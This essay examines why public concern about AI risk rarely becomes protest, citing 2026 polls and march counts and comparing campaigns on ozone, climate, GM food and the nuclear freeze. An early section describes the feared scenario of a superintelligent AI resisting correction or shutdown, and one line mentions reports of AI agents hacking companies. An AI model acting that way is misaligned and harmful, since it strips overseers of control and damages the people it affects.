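# How movements mobilise public concern about AI risk, and what makes their message hard to distort

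## Concern about AI risk and the campaigns that try to mobilise it

Since 2023 a handful of campaign groups, most of them in the United States and Britain, have tried to make governments and companies slow, pause or ban the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Most people in both countries tell pollsters that they want limits on the technology, but very few have joined a campaign. The largest marches have drawn hundreds of people, perhaps a thousand, in cities where other causes have drawn far bigger crowds. Researchers who study social movements have long asked why worry so seldom leads to action and why a campaign's message often changes before it reaches the public, and both questions now apply to AI.

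### What campaigners fear

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line, adjusting billions of numerical settings until it performs well on examples and tests. The finished system may be very capable without its developers being able to fully explain how it works or predict what it will do in situations they never tested. Campaigners ask what happens if companies keep training AI this way until they reach superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Such a system might pursue an aim its developers did not intend, and might plan well enough to stop anyone from correcting it or switching it off.

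Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and an author of the field's standard textbook, told the campaign group PauseAI in February 2026 that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". He added that most experts put the chance of extinction somewhere between 10 and 50 percent if companies build superintelligence (PauseAI press release, 2026).

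Some marchers do not think the danger is close. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence and joined a London march that month, doubted that any current model has catastrophic abilities, but still worried most about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip story, in which a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips turns everything in reach into them, including people. Most of the other people in Transformer's report from the march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, had come about something else. Illustrators complained that AI companies copy their work, and others talked about children, corporate power or the water that data centres use. These are near-term harms, which people already see or expect soon. Campaigners who prioritise them have often worked separately from those most concerned about extinction.

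### The campaign groups

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 with active members in more than 14 countries, wants a pause in the development of more capable AI systems, either temporarily or until stated conditions are met. Some groups call this a "freeze". PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI is a separate group that opposes superintelligence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly from a senior member of Stop AI, and that both groups then condemned violence.

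ControlAI, a London organisation that lobbies legislators for limits on superintelligence, campaigned in the city before the British government's AI summit in November 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs Team Human, a pledge for a global slowdown. It recruits through video creators, who have more than 300 million subscribers combined according to the pledge's website, *#TeamHuman*, though that total must count many people more than once.

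Irreplaceable is the newest of the American groups. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it, and it launched in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI". It has drawn heavily on existing organisations. The page for its first nationwide protest, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 22 partners, including a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Its nearest British counterpart is Pull the Plug, which a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and a former film story editor set up at the end of 2025 to demand that citizens' assemblies decide how companies may develop AI.

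### The polls and the marches

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 and published the results in October. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults held that view, while a quarter were content with the pace and 8% wanted it faster. The margin of error is plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. Majorities in both parties said "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Adults agreed more widely on control, with about eight in ten calling it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press's report on the poll, published by Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

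British figures are older or less direct. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another advocacy group, reported that 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans in a 2023 poll by ControlAI and YouGov. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, later found that 72% of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, which is a much milder view than support for a ban.

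On 28 February 2026, PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in London. The march seems to have drawn about 300 people. Transformer's reporter estimated 300 at the peak, PauseAI's press release claimed "more than 300", and PauseAI UK later settled on "around 300". Pull the Plug's total of 500 covers the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. Evans (2026), a hostile columnist, put the crowd at 100 in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, but that figure was for the warm-up rally before what appears to have been the same march.

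The later figure of 1,000, for a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026, is much less reliable. It comes from an article on a trade news site, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), which does not specify where the rally took place or who did the counting. PauseAI did describe the rally as its largest so far.

Irreplaceable's walkout took place on 20 October across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's reporter found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. A count from one site is weak evidence of the national total, but if every site had drawn the same number, the total would have been about 1,200.

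Other protests drew crowds in the same range. Nearly 200 people marched between AI companies' offices in San Francisco in March, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen people outside a software conference on 17 September. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, reported that hundreds followed giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg through London on 5 December.

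Sixty-four percent of American adults is more than 160 million people, far more than these crowds, but the comparison is a little unfair because answering a pollster takes little effort and every movement mobilises only a small part of its sympathisers. Turnout has also grown. PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, had two participants, and one in the summer of 2025 had a few dozen. If the November figure is even roughly right, turnout has grown several hundredfold in three years.

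### Why worry does not become action

People often treat concern, salience and mobilisation as the same thing. Concern is the worry about AI that people report when asked, whether or not they act on it. Salience is how high AI risk ranks among the issues they think about and vote on. Mobilisation is the step from concern to action, such as signing a petition, donating, voting on the issue or marching.

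The AP-NORC poll measured concern about AI, but respondents did not have to rank AI against issues such as rent or health care. They rated several possible aims of AI policy, and rated protecting workers about as highly as human control. A person can sincerely call human control "extremely important" in September and not think about it again before voting in November. Even voters who do think about it may not see how to act on it with their vote, since 39% of adults said neither party could do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

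Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, but few people took to the streets. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. The San Francisco rally that same week drew two dozen people. Tens of thousands means at least 20,000, so even if everyone at the November rally had been one of these new members, at least nineteen in twenty of them did not attend. Signing is much easier than marching. An open letter for a prohibition on superintelligence had 108,738 signatures when PauseAI, which supports it, wrote *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. That was a few hundred times the number who later marched in London.

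Part of the explanation is that people have an incentive to let others protest, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign wins, everyone enjoys the result, including those who stayed at home. A purely self-interested person therefore joins only if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *b* is their personal benefit from success, *c* is what they give up by taking part, and *p* is how much one more participant raises the chance of success, which is tiny in a large campaign.

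As an invented example, suppose a pause would cut each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points, and one extra marcher makes the pause more likely by one in ten million. Marching then lowers that person's own risk of death by one in a hundred million, and driving a few miles to the march would cancel this out. But for someone who also counts other people's lives, one person's marching saves about three lives on average across 340 million Americans, which is a large benefit for an afternoon's effort. Free-riding therefore need not stop people who act for others, which may be why the first recruits to such campaigns are often people who reason this way.

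As a computer science student, Benjamin Schmidt thought a superior machine was at least fifty years off, doubted that anyone would be foolish enough to build one they could not control, and assumed that if someone did, others would deal with it. Schmidt has since given up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign with PauseAI in Germany, and tells the story in Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, had a different reason for doing nothing. Theusch expects to lose the job to self-driving trucks and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". An appeal to civic duty would not answer Theusch's doubt that acting would help.

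Some people who haven't joined a campaign may simply never have been asked. For years, most people who worried about existential risk worked inside AI companies, think tanks and government, and many still think this works better than public campaigning. Their work contributed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded, and to parts of the European Union's AI Act.

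Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, lists five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. A trigger event is an accident, scandal or revelation that suddenly draws public attention to a risk, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear power. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, the group judged that AI had not yet had one, and that people were still more infatuated with AI tools than afraid of them. The news of September 2026 looks like at least a small trigger event. The list also suggests that a campaign's message explains only part of its success, because a movement with an excellent message could still lack money or a leader.

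### Frames and distortion

A frame is the choice of what a message presents as the problem, who is to blame and what should be done. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing into three tasks: identifying a problem and who is to blame, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to act. On the Team Human page, the problem is a handful of companies racing to build something they do not fully understand, the remedy is a slowdown by international agreement, and the reason to sign is that "governments won't act without seeing how much the public cares". Theusch, the truck driver, already sees a version of this problem, but he lacks the call to action, or any reason to believe in it.

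A message is distorted when people take it to claim or demand something different from what the sender's own words say. Disagreeing with a message does not distort it. When President Trump objects that slowing down would hand China an advantage, he disputes the consequences of the campaigners' demand without changing the demand itself. Evans, the columnist at the London march, jokingly called it a "stop-the-bots demonstration", and a reader who knew the march only from the column would misunderstand what the campaigners wanted. PauseAI had asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause in developing the most advanced systems, which would leave existing bots running. However, Pull the Plug marched under the same banners with different aims, and when several groups speak at once it is harder to say whose words are the standard.

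### Three hypotheses

Three conditions might help to explain when concern becomes mobilisation and when a message stays intact. Each could affect the two outcomes differently.

People who know roughly how developers train AI systems, and why control might fail, should find the warnings more believable and so be readier to act. They should also notice caricatures of the message more quickly. But this knowledge might protect the message from distortion without raising turnout. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Joseph Miller, who directs the British branch, described the September surge to Foot. In his account, "the message clicks" with a blunt public statement that AI researchers think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which doesn't explain how AI works.

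The cost to the public is what a proposed measure would take from ordinary people in money, jobs, convenience or forgone benefits. A halt to new AI systems, for example, might delay a medical treatment for years. The effort of joining a campaign, such as spending an afternoon on a march, is not part of this cost. The hypothesis is that people mobilise more readily for measures that take little from them. Cost might also make a campaign's message easier to distort, since opponents can exaggerate a real sacrifice more easily than they can invent one. A proposal that demands a large sacrifice could therefore attract many committed recruits and still be badly distorted. Miller takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which won although abolition was extremely expensive. How much that counts against the hypothesis depends on how much of the expense fell on ordinary people.

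A campaign can also unite around a single policy demand short enough for a placard. People with different concerns, such as illustrators and computer scientists, can all sign it, and anyone who hears a garbled version can check it against the original wording. But a demand that short, such as a call for a pause, can't specify how long the pause would last, which systems it would cover or who would verify it, and opponents can fill in those details as they please. Campaigners also disagree about whether agreeing on a demand is possible or worthwhile. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate groups quarrel constantly but stay together because they share one overall goal, and wondered whether AI's critics could ever agree on theirs. The writer Anton Leicht thinks a broad movement would probably fall for "reductive overtones" and muddy the policy debate, in which case gaining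 supporters could distort a campaign's message.

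## What earlier campaigns show: ozone, climate, genetically modified food and the nuclear freeze

Four of the many past campaigns to restrain technologies bear closely on the three hypotheses. Sixteen years after the first scientific warning about the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase out the main chemicals that damage it. The United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops for several years. The American movement for a nuclear freeze brought perhaps a million people to a single march. It never won a freeze, but President Reagan did return to arms control.

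### A hole in a shield

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Scientists had suggested three years earlier that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that Molina and Rowland's hypothesis was "purely speculative". But the warnings soon led American shoppers to cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from all but essential aerosols.

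Few of those shoppers could have explained the chemistry, and the sociologist Sheldon Ungar thought it unrealistic to expect them to. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), he argued that as specialists learn more, everyone else becomes ignorant of a larger share of what is known. Ungar thought ozone reached the public for two reasons. First, it came with "bridging metaphors", familiar images that convey a technical idea to people without the training. The ozone layer was a shield with a hole in it. Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* compares this to the shields around the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek*, whose viewers knew that a ship without shields was in danger. Second, ozone loss caused what Ungar called a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk in everyday life. Anyone who sunbathed could picture the harm. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric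 scientist who helped to explain the Antarctic hole, similarly said in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* that people understood that damage to the ozone layer meant more skin cancer.

The Antarctic ozone hole cannot explain why American shoppers turned against aerosols, because scientists reported it only in 1985, about a decade later. The image of ozone as a protective shield is older and may have helped. But a good metaphor was evidently not enough by itself, since Europeans could have used the same one, and the public in most European countries stayed fairly indifferent to ozone in the 1970s.

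Climate change, in Ungar's view, had neither a metaphor nor a hot crisis. "Greenhouse effect" is a metaphor too, but people build greenhouses on purpose, plants do well in them, and nothing in the image is broken or under attack. In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992), Ungar found that scientists' warnings drew little public attention until the American drought of the summer of 1988, and that people became less receptive again as the memory of the drought faded. In *Social Scares and Global Warming* (1995), Ungar doubted that the factors behind the ozone treaties would carry over to climate, and suggested that deep cuts in emissions might need extreme events frightening enough to set off a social scare. If so, a trigger event could raise some of the concern that the metaphor raised about ozone.

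The ozone hole was so memorable that people attached it to the wrong problem. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016) reports that eight in ten Spaniards think it is the key physical cause of climate change. The planet is warming mainly because carbon dioxide and other gases slow the escape of heat. This confusion arose without anyone having to attack the message. A vivid image can get people to act without teaching them how the problem works, and they may then apply the image to other problems it seems to fit.

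### What each treaty would have cost

Ozone and climate differ in much more than their metaphors. Sunstein argues that the United States led the effort on ozone because it was an extraordinary bargain for Americans, and refused to join the effort on climate because it looked like a bad deal.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. Reagan's budget officials had been sceptical of strict controls, but the President's Council of Economic Advisers then calculated that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, even by industry's estimate. The EPA put the benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion and the costs at $21 billion, or about 170 to one. If no other country had joined, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. These figures rest on a projection of more than five million American deaths from skin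 cancer by 2165, and Sunstein concedes that the EPA perhaps had an interest in making the treaty look good. But even if the agency overstated the treaty's benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that this would most likely cost the country $325 billion, with a range of $91 billion to $852 billion depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Prominent analyses put the benefits to Americans far below the costs. Months before the Kyoto negotiations, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or leave developing countries without commitments. The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries a long exemption, yet the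 Senate ratified it unanimously. Senators seem to have objected to such exemptions much more when the treaty was expensive.

The argument over Kyoto also fits the suspicion that opponents find it easier to exaggerate a real sacrifice than to invent one. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year. An industry-funded study put the total cost at $2,700 per household a year, with 2.4 million jobs lost. Sunstein considers the study's figures "wildly inflated" but notes that they were widely publicised. Opponents of the ozone measures had also warned of job losses, particularly in Europe, but in the United States they had less of a sacrifice to exaggerate, since a shopper who gave up an aerosol deodorant could buy another kind.

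Governments pushed hardest for action that would cost them little, and some reversed their positions between the ozone and climate treaties. Britain, where the chemical company ICI made CFCs for export, was among the most reluctant in the ozone talks, and European leaders accused the Americans of scaremongering. Britain led on climate, but in 1997 its emissions were already 5% below their 1990 level. Germany's were 10% below, because the East German economy had collapsed after reunification. DuPont's reversal on CFCs fits the same pattern, since by 1986 it was making progress on safe substitutes and stood to sell them worldwide if every country had to stop using CFCs.

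All this explains government decisions better than it explains public mobilisation. The best evidence about the public is the aerosol boycott, in which giving up aerosol sprays was both the way to take part and the sacrifice. In Olson's terms, *c* was so small that even people with very little influence on the outcome had hardly any reason to hold back. We can't tell from the boycott whether Americans would have marched for a measure that burdened them as little.

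The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein had understated how much climate change differs from ozone depletion. Far more activities cause climate change, and countries need a much wider and deeper range of measures to deal with it. Magraw also denied that anyone can meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change. Sunstein's history doesn't depend on that dispute, because it concerns what officials believed at the time, not whether they were right. Magraw's point about breadth is harder to answer. CFCs were one family of chemicals from a small number of producers, and The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us* stresses that phasing them out required no change in anyone's way of life. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Such a broad target makes measures expensive. It also makes a single demand hard to write,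 because no equivalent of "stop making CFCs" covers heating, transport, steel and farming all at once. The cost and the lack of a single demand may therefore have the same cause.

### The rise and fall of the nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the vehicles that deliver them. Under this mutual halt, neither side would have to disarm first. Forsberg also argued that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial one, because any new missile or test that inspectors found would be a violation.

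Earlier peace campaigns had usually opposed one weapon at a time. Forsberg thought most people avoided them because they involved technical arguments and asked the United States to act alone. She predicted that a mutual freeze "would attract overwhelming popular support". In *Freeze AI!* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely attributes much of what followed to the proposal being simple, ambitious and mutual.

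The freeze faced its first test that November, when Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other local activists put it on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that also voted for Reagan. Reagan was a long-standing critic of arms control, and the way the new administration's officials talked about nuclear war helped the movement a lot. One said the country could recover fully from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around", since people could dig their own shelters.

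By March 1982 more than 150 town meetings in Vermont had endorsed the freeze, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield had introduced a resolution for it in Congress. On 12 June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. That autumn the freeze passed in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Together with many local ballots, these votes covered about a third of the American electorate. Polls in the early 1980s generally found around seven in ten Americans in favour.

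Congress was slower. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes, 204–202. It passed one by 278–149 in May 1983, after weeks of amendments had loosened the text so much that members could vote for both the freeze and new weapons. Later that month the House released money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected the freeze by 58–40 in October. Politicians had adopted the movement's word without its policy, and a short demand may make this kind of distortion more likely.

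Reagan's change of position is harder to date than the movement's admirers sometimes suggest. His administration opened talks with the Soviet Union on missiles in Europe in late 1981 and on long-range weapons in June 1982. In April 1982 he told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you", but that November he suggested that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, it might be worth going to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and proposing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. The Soviet side left the talks at the end of that year, after American missiles arrived in Europe. Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984, and the two countries resumed negotiations in 1985.

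By then the movement was shrinking. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, supported the freeze in 1984 and lost 49 states to Reagan. Millions of people who favoured the freeze must have voted for the president who opposed it. Their concern was real, but either the freeze wasn't important enough to them to decide their vote, or Reagan's softer tone had reassured them.

### Experts who lose an argument

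Some activists are always campaigning against nuclear weapons, but whether others join them varies. In *How to Save the World*, an essay on these citizen campaigns, the sociologist David Meyer describes a march to a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 2023. It seems to have drawn a couple of dozen people, although the film about Robert Oppenheimer was in cinemas at the time. Meyer thinks shifts in politics and policy explain more of the variation in whether others join than activists' claims or tactics do, which would mean that a campaign's message has a fairly small effect.

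Experts on nuclear policy usually argue in private as long as each faction expects a hearing and trusts the others not to make a gross mistake. When a faction loses that trust, it turns to the public for help. Meyer takes this idea from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed that the losers of any political fight have an interest in bringing in more people. Meyer says the experts act more from desperation than from faith in democracy, because mobilising the public is slow and uncertain and they would rather have won the argument in private. The failure of the SALT II arms treaty and Reagan's hostility to negotiation put supporters of arms control in this position around 1980, and they brought expertise and respectability to the freeze movement.

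Meyer argues that movements decline when institutions appear able to manage the problem again, even if they haven't solved it. Movements form around demands that fit on a placard, and "Yes to arms control" no longer sounds urgent once a president who had scorned arms control starts negotiating. The broad coalition then becomes hard to hold together. A government can therefore weaken a movement by giving it part of what it wants.

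The freeze fits this account well. Forsberg's demand was the same in 1985 as in 1982, a freeze would have placed no greater burden on Americans, and the public still knew what a nuclear explosion does. These three conditions changed too little to explain why the movement grew and then shrank, but the politics did change. This is probably the strongest evidence in the four cases that the three conditions are not a full explanation, though the movement may still have needed a simple demand that placed little burden on the public in order to grow when the opportunity came.

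Meyer's theory also has a weakness. If experts are always somewhat divided, an observer can nearly always find a split that came before a protest movement, but predicting which split will produce one is much harder. The theory would be more convincing with a count of the times experts lost, appealed to the public and got no response.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

Europeans turned against GM food in about three years. American shipments of GM soya arrived in 1996, the same year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Both the disease and the cloning made people uneasy about what scientists and food companies were doing to animals and food, though neither involved GM crops. By 1999 the European Union had in effect stopped approving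 new GM crops. European farmers today grow only one GM crop, on roughly a thousandth of the area that GM crops cover in the United States.

People did not need to understand genetics to oppose GM food. In European surveys of the late 1990s, only about a third of people knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. Opponents mostly argued that GM food was unjust or morally unacceptable, and many aimed their anger at one American company, Monsanto. The industry lobbied heavily but failed to overcome the opposition.

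Shoppers gave up very little by rejecting GM food. Companies had designed the early GM crops to resist weedkiller or insects, which helped farmers, but the food was no tastier and not noticeably cheaper. Supermarkets that dropped it could easily sell ordinary food instead. Europe also kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, so the price of meat did not become an argument against the campaign. If the first products had included a cheap cure for a common disease, the campaign might have attracted fewer supporters.

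### How much difference protest made

When policy changes after a protest, the protest may have played no part in the change. Politicians rarely admit that protesters influenced them, as Meyer points out, so interviews and memoirs are poor evidence. Historians have to infer the effect of protests from policy changes that are otherwise hard to explain.

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who examined several such campaigns in 2023 for lessons about AI, put numbers on the inference. Each estimate is the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them:

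effect = P(outcome | protests) − P(outcome | no protests)

If a ban had a 30% chance without protest and a 60% chance with it, the effect of protest is 30 percentage points. Harrison at first subtracted the probability without protest from 100%, which would give 70 points here, because it treats a ban that happened as having become certain. Harrison changed the definition after a reader objected.

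| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specific emissions cuts in British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| European halt to new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards the nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
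| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed the freeze movement | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These ranges are educated guesses. Harrison spent a few hours on each case, apart from a longer study of GM food, and did not calculate the ranges from data. Another reader of the same books could easily double or halve them. Harrison had also taken part in AI protests and acknowledged the possible bias. Nearly all the cases ended with some kind of restraint. Because the list leaves out the many protests that achieved nothing, it can show that protest sometimes works but is a poor guide to how often.

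The ozone campaign had almost everything in its favour, yet Harrison's figures for it are among the lowest. This may be because the conditions that make a policy easy to win can also make a campaign for it less necessary. A measure that saves lives for very little money may pass without a movement, and the United States government had strong reasons of its own to want the Montreal Protocol.

The highest figure is for British climate policy, where the science is hard to picture and cutting emissions is expensive. It refers largely to the protest group Extinction Rebellion, which began its campaign in 2018. Harrison thinks the group brought forward Britain's pledge to reach net zero emissions by 2050 by one to three years, and encouraged local councils to adopt 2030 targets. This is some evidence against the cost hypothesis. But a pledge for 2050 required almost no sacrifice from anyone in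 2019, and voters may accept such a pledge more readily than the measures needed to meet it.

### Is the freeze a model for AI?

The organisers of the 2026 "Freeze AI Now" campaign took the word "freeze" from Forsberg's nuclear freeze movement, and writers disagree about whether they should have borrowed anything from it. Lovely thinks the movement's history shows how to stop what he calls the "Obsoleting Project", the race among companies to build machines that replace people. The nuclear freeze began with a dry document and a few local activists, and within two years it had united radical pacifists, mainstream Democrats, retired admirals, trade unions and people who wanted a balanced budget. The Catholic bishops gave it what the historian Henry Maar calls its "moral backbone". Experts dominated the nuclear debate in the early 1980s, as they dominate the AI debate now, and Lovely argues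 that the freeze movement opened the debate to everyone else by making a demand anyone could understand.

Lovely came to this view while writing a book. He says on its website, Obsolete, that studying how the movement changed Reagan's position helped convince him that stopping AI is "ambitious, but eminently achievable". He once had a more modest main recommendation, that governments should "build a pause button", a means of halting AI development if necessary. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* he rejects this as inadequate and says its main attraction was that nobody could object to it. Forsberg had likewise expected a bigger, simpler demand to attract more people than a cautious one.

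In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Noah Rothman (2026), a writer at the conservative magazine *National Review*, criticises the campaigners for taking the freeze as their model. He calls them the most dogmatic opponents of AI and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Critics in the 1980s argued that a freeze would have locked in Soviet advantages, notably the new missiles aimed at Western Europe, and removed Moscow's reason to bargain. They could later point to the 1987 treaty under which both sides destroyed all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, whereas a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet ones in place.

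Lovely and Rothman are partly judging different things. Lovely's evidence is about whether the movement could mobilise people and influence a president, while Krauthammer's complaint was that the policy was bad. Anyone who wants to use the freeze as a model for AI has to show both that a similar campaign could grow and that halting development would make people safer. The march in Central Park is evidence only that such a campaign could grow.

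The history moderately supports Lovely on the narrower question of influence. Meyer regards the return to arms control as a response to the movement, and believes it gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room for the reforms that ended the Cold War. Harrison's 20–40 points are a large effect for a protest movement, but other causes could also have mattered a lot, including Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons, European allies' desire for talks and Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. Harrison's figure for the treaties themselves is much lower, at 5–15 points.

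The nuclear freeze is also an imperfect comparison for AI. Most people in 1982 knew that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, whereas no AI system has yet caused a comparable catastrophe. Two governments controlled almost all the world's nuclear weapons and could have frozen their arsenals by agreement, while advanced AI is built by private companies in several countries. A nuclear freeze would have deprived most Americans of nothing and spared them the taxes for new missiles, but hundreds of millions of people use AI, and many expect to benefit from better versions.

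### Scoring the four cases

The table gives rough scores for each case on the three conditions. The understanding column shows only whether people had a workable idea of the danger.

| Case | Did the public grasp the danger? | Cost to the public | Single demand? | Other likely causes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, through the image of a shield | Very low | Yes: stop making CFCs | The Antarctic hole; substitutes; American self-interest | Worldwide phase-out |
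| Climate, up to Kyoto | Poorly | High, and easy to exaggerate | No | The 1988 drought, soon forgotten | The United States stayed out |
| GM food in Europe | Poorly | Low | Mostly: keep it out | Mad cow disease; Dolly the sheep | No new approvals for several years |
| Nuclear freeze | Yes, though not the technical strategy | Low | Yes: a mutual halt | Split among experts; Reagan's rhetoric | No freeze, but a return to arms control |

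Public understanding has the least support as a condition for success. European opponents of GM food succeeded without it, so it can't be necessary, although it may still help. Low cost and a single demand fit the cases better, but both predict the same four results, so we can't separate their effects. Every low-cost campaign also had a demand that was at least fairly simple, and the one expensive campaign had no single demand.

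The cases also cannot rule out that neither a cheap measure nor a clear demand mattered much. Every campaign that had some success also had help from a trigger event or a split among experts, and in the ozone case from a government with a strong interest of its own. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and these four campaigns cover only three of them. Adding trigger events and expert splits would raise the number of combinations to thirty-two. It is also uncertain how to score the outcomes. If only a full victory counts, the nuclear freeze becomes a failure despite a cheap measure and a very clear demand, and both hypotheses look weaker.

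Separating the effect of low cost from the effect of a single demand would require campaigns that had only one of the two, such as a campaign for an expensive measure short enough to fit on a placard. The abolition of slavery in the British Empire may be one example, depending on who bore the expense. A freeze on AI would probably be another.

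## How much of the science the public needs to understand

A movement can succeed without the public understanding much of the science. Europeans turned against GM food although most of them did not know that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. AI could be a harder case because shoppers could see the food they were refusing, whereas nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and cause a catastrophe. People who can't picture the danger have to rely on arguments about it.

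### Whether people must be able to explain their cause

Some people who doubt that AI can produce a mass movement argue that people join only when they understand a cause well enough to explain it. A random passer-by can say roughly how nuclear technology goes wrong: a chain reaction in radioactive material runs out of control by accident, or a government sets one off in a war. The same passer-by would struggle to explain how a successor to today's chatbots could kill everyone. Many readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make that case, would probably struggle too.

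People who feel they don't understand the science may not get involved, and supporters who can't explain the cause may fail to recruit others. Small differences in how well people explain a cause could matter a lot for recruitment. Suppose each new supporter talks to twenty people. If supporters explain the cause well and persuade one in ten, each brings in two more, and the movement keeps growing. If they explain it badly and persuade one in thirty, each brings in fewer than one, and growth eventually stops.

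But people probably know less about nuclear weapons than the argument implies. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people think they understand everyday devices such as zips and locks until someone asks them for a step-by-step explanation. The marchers in Central Park in 1982 could surely describe what a bomb does to a city, and they marched even though far fewer of them could have said why uranium atoms split.

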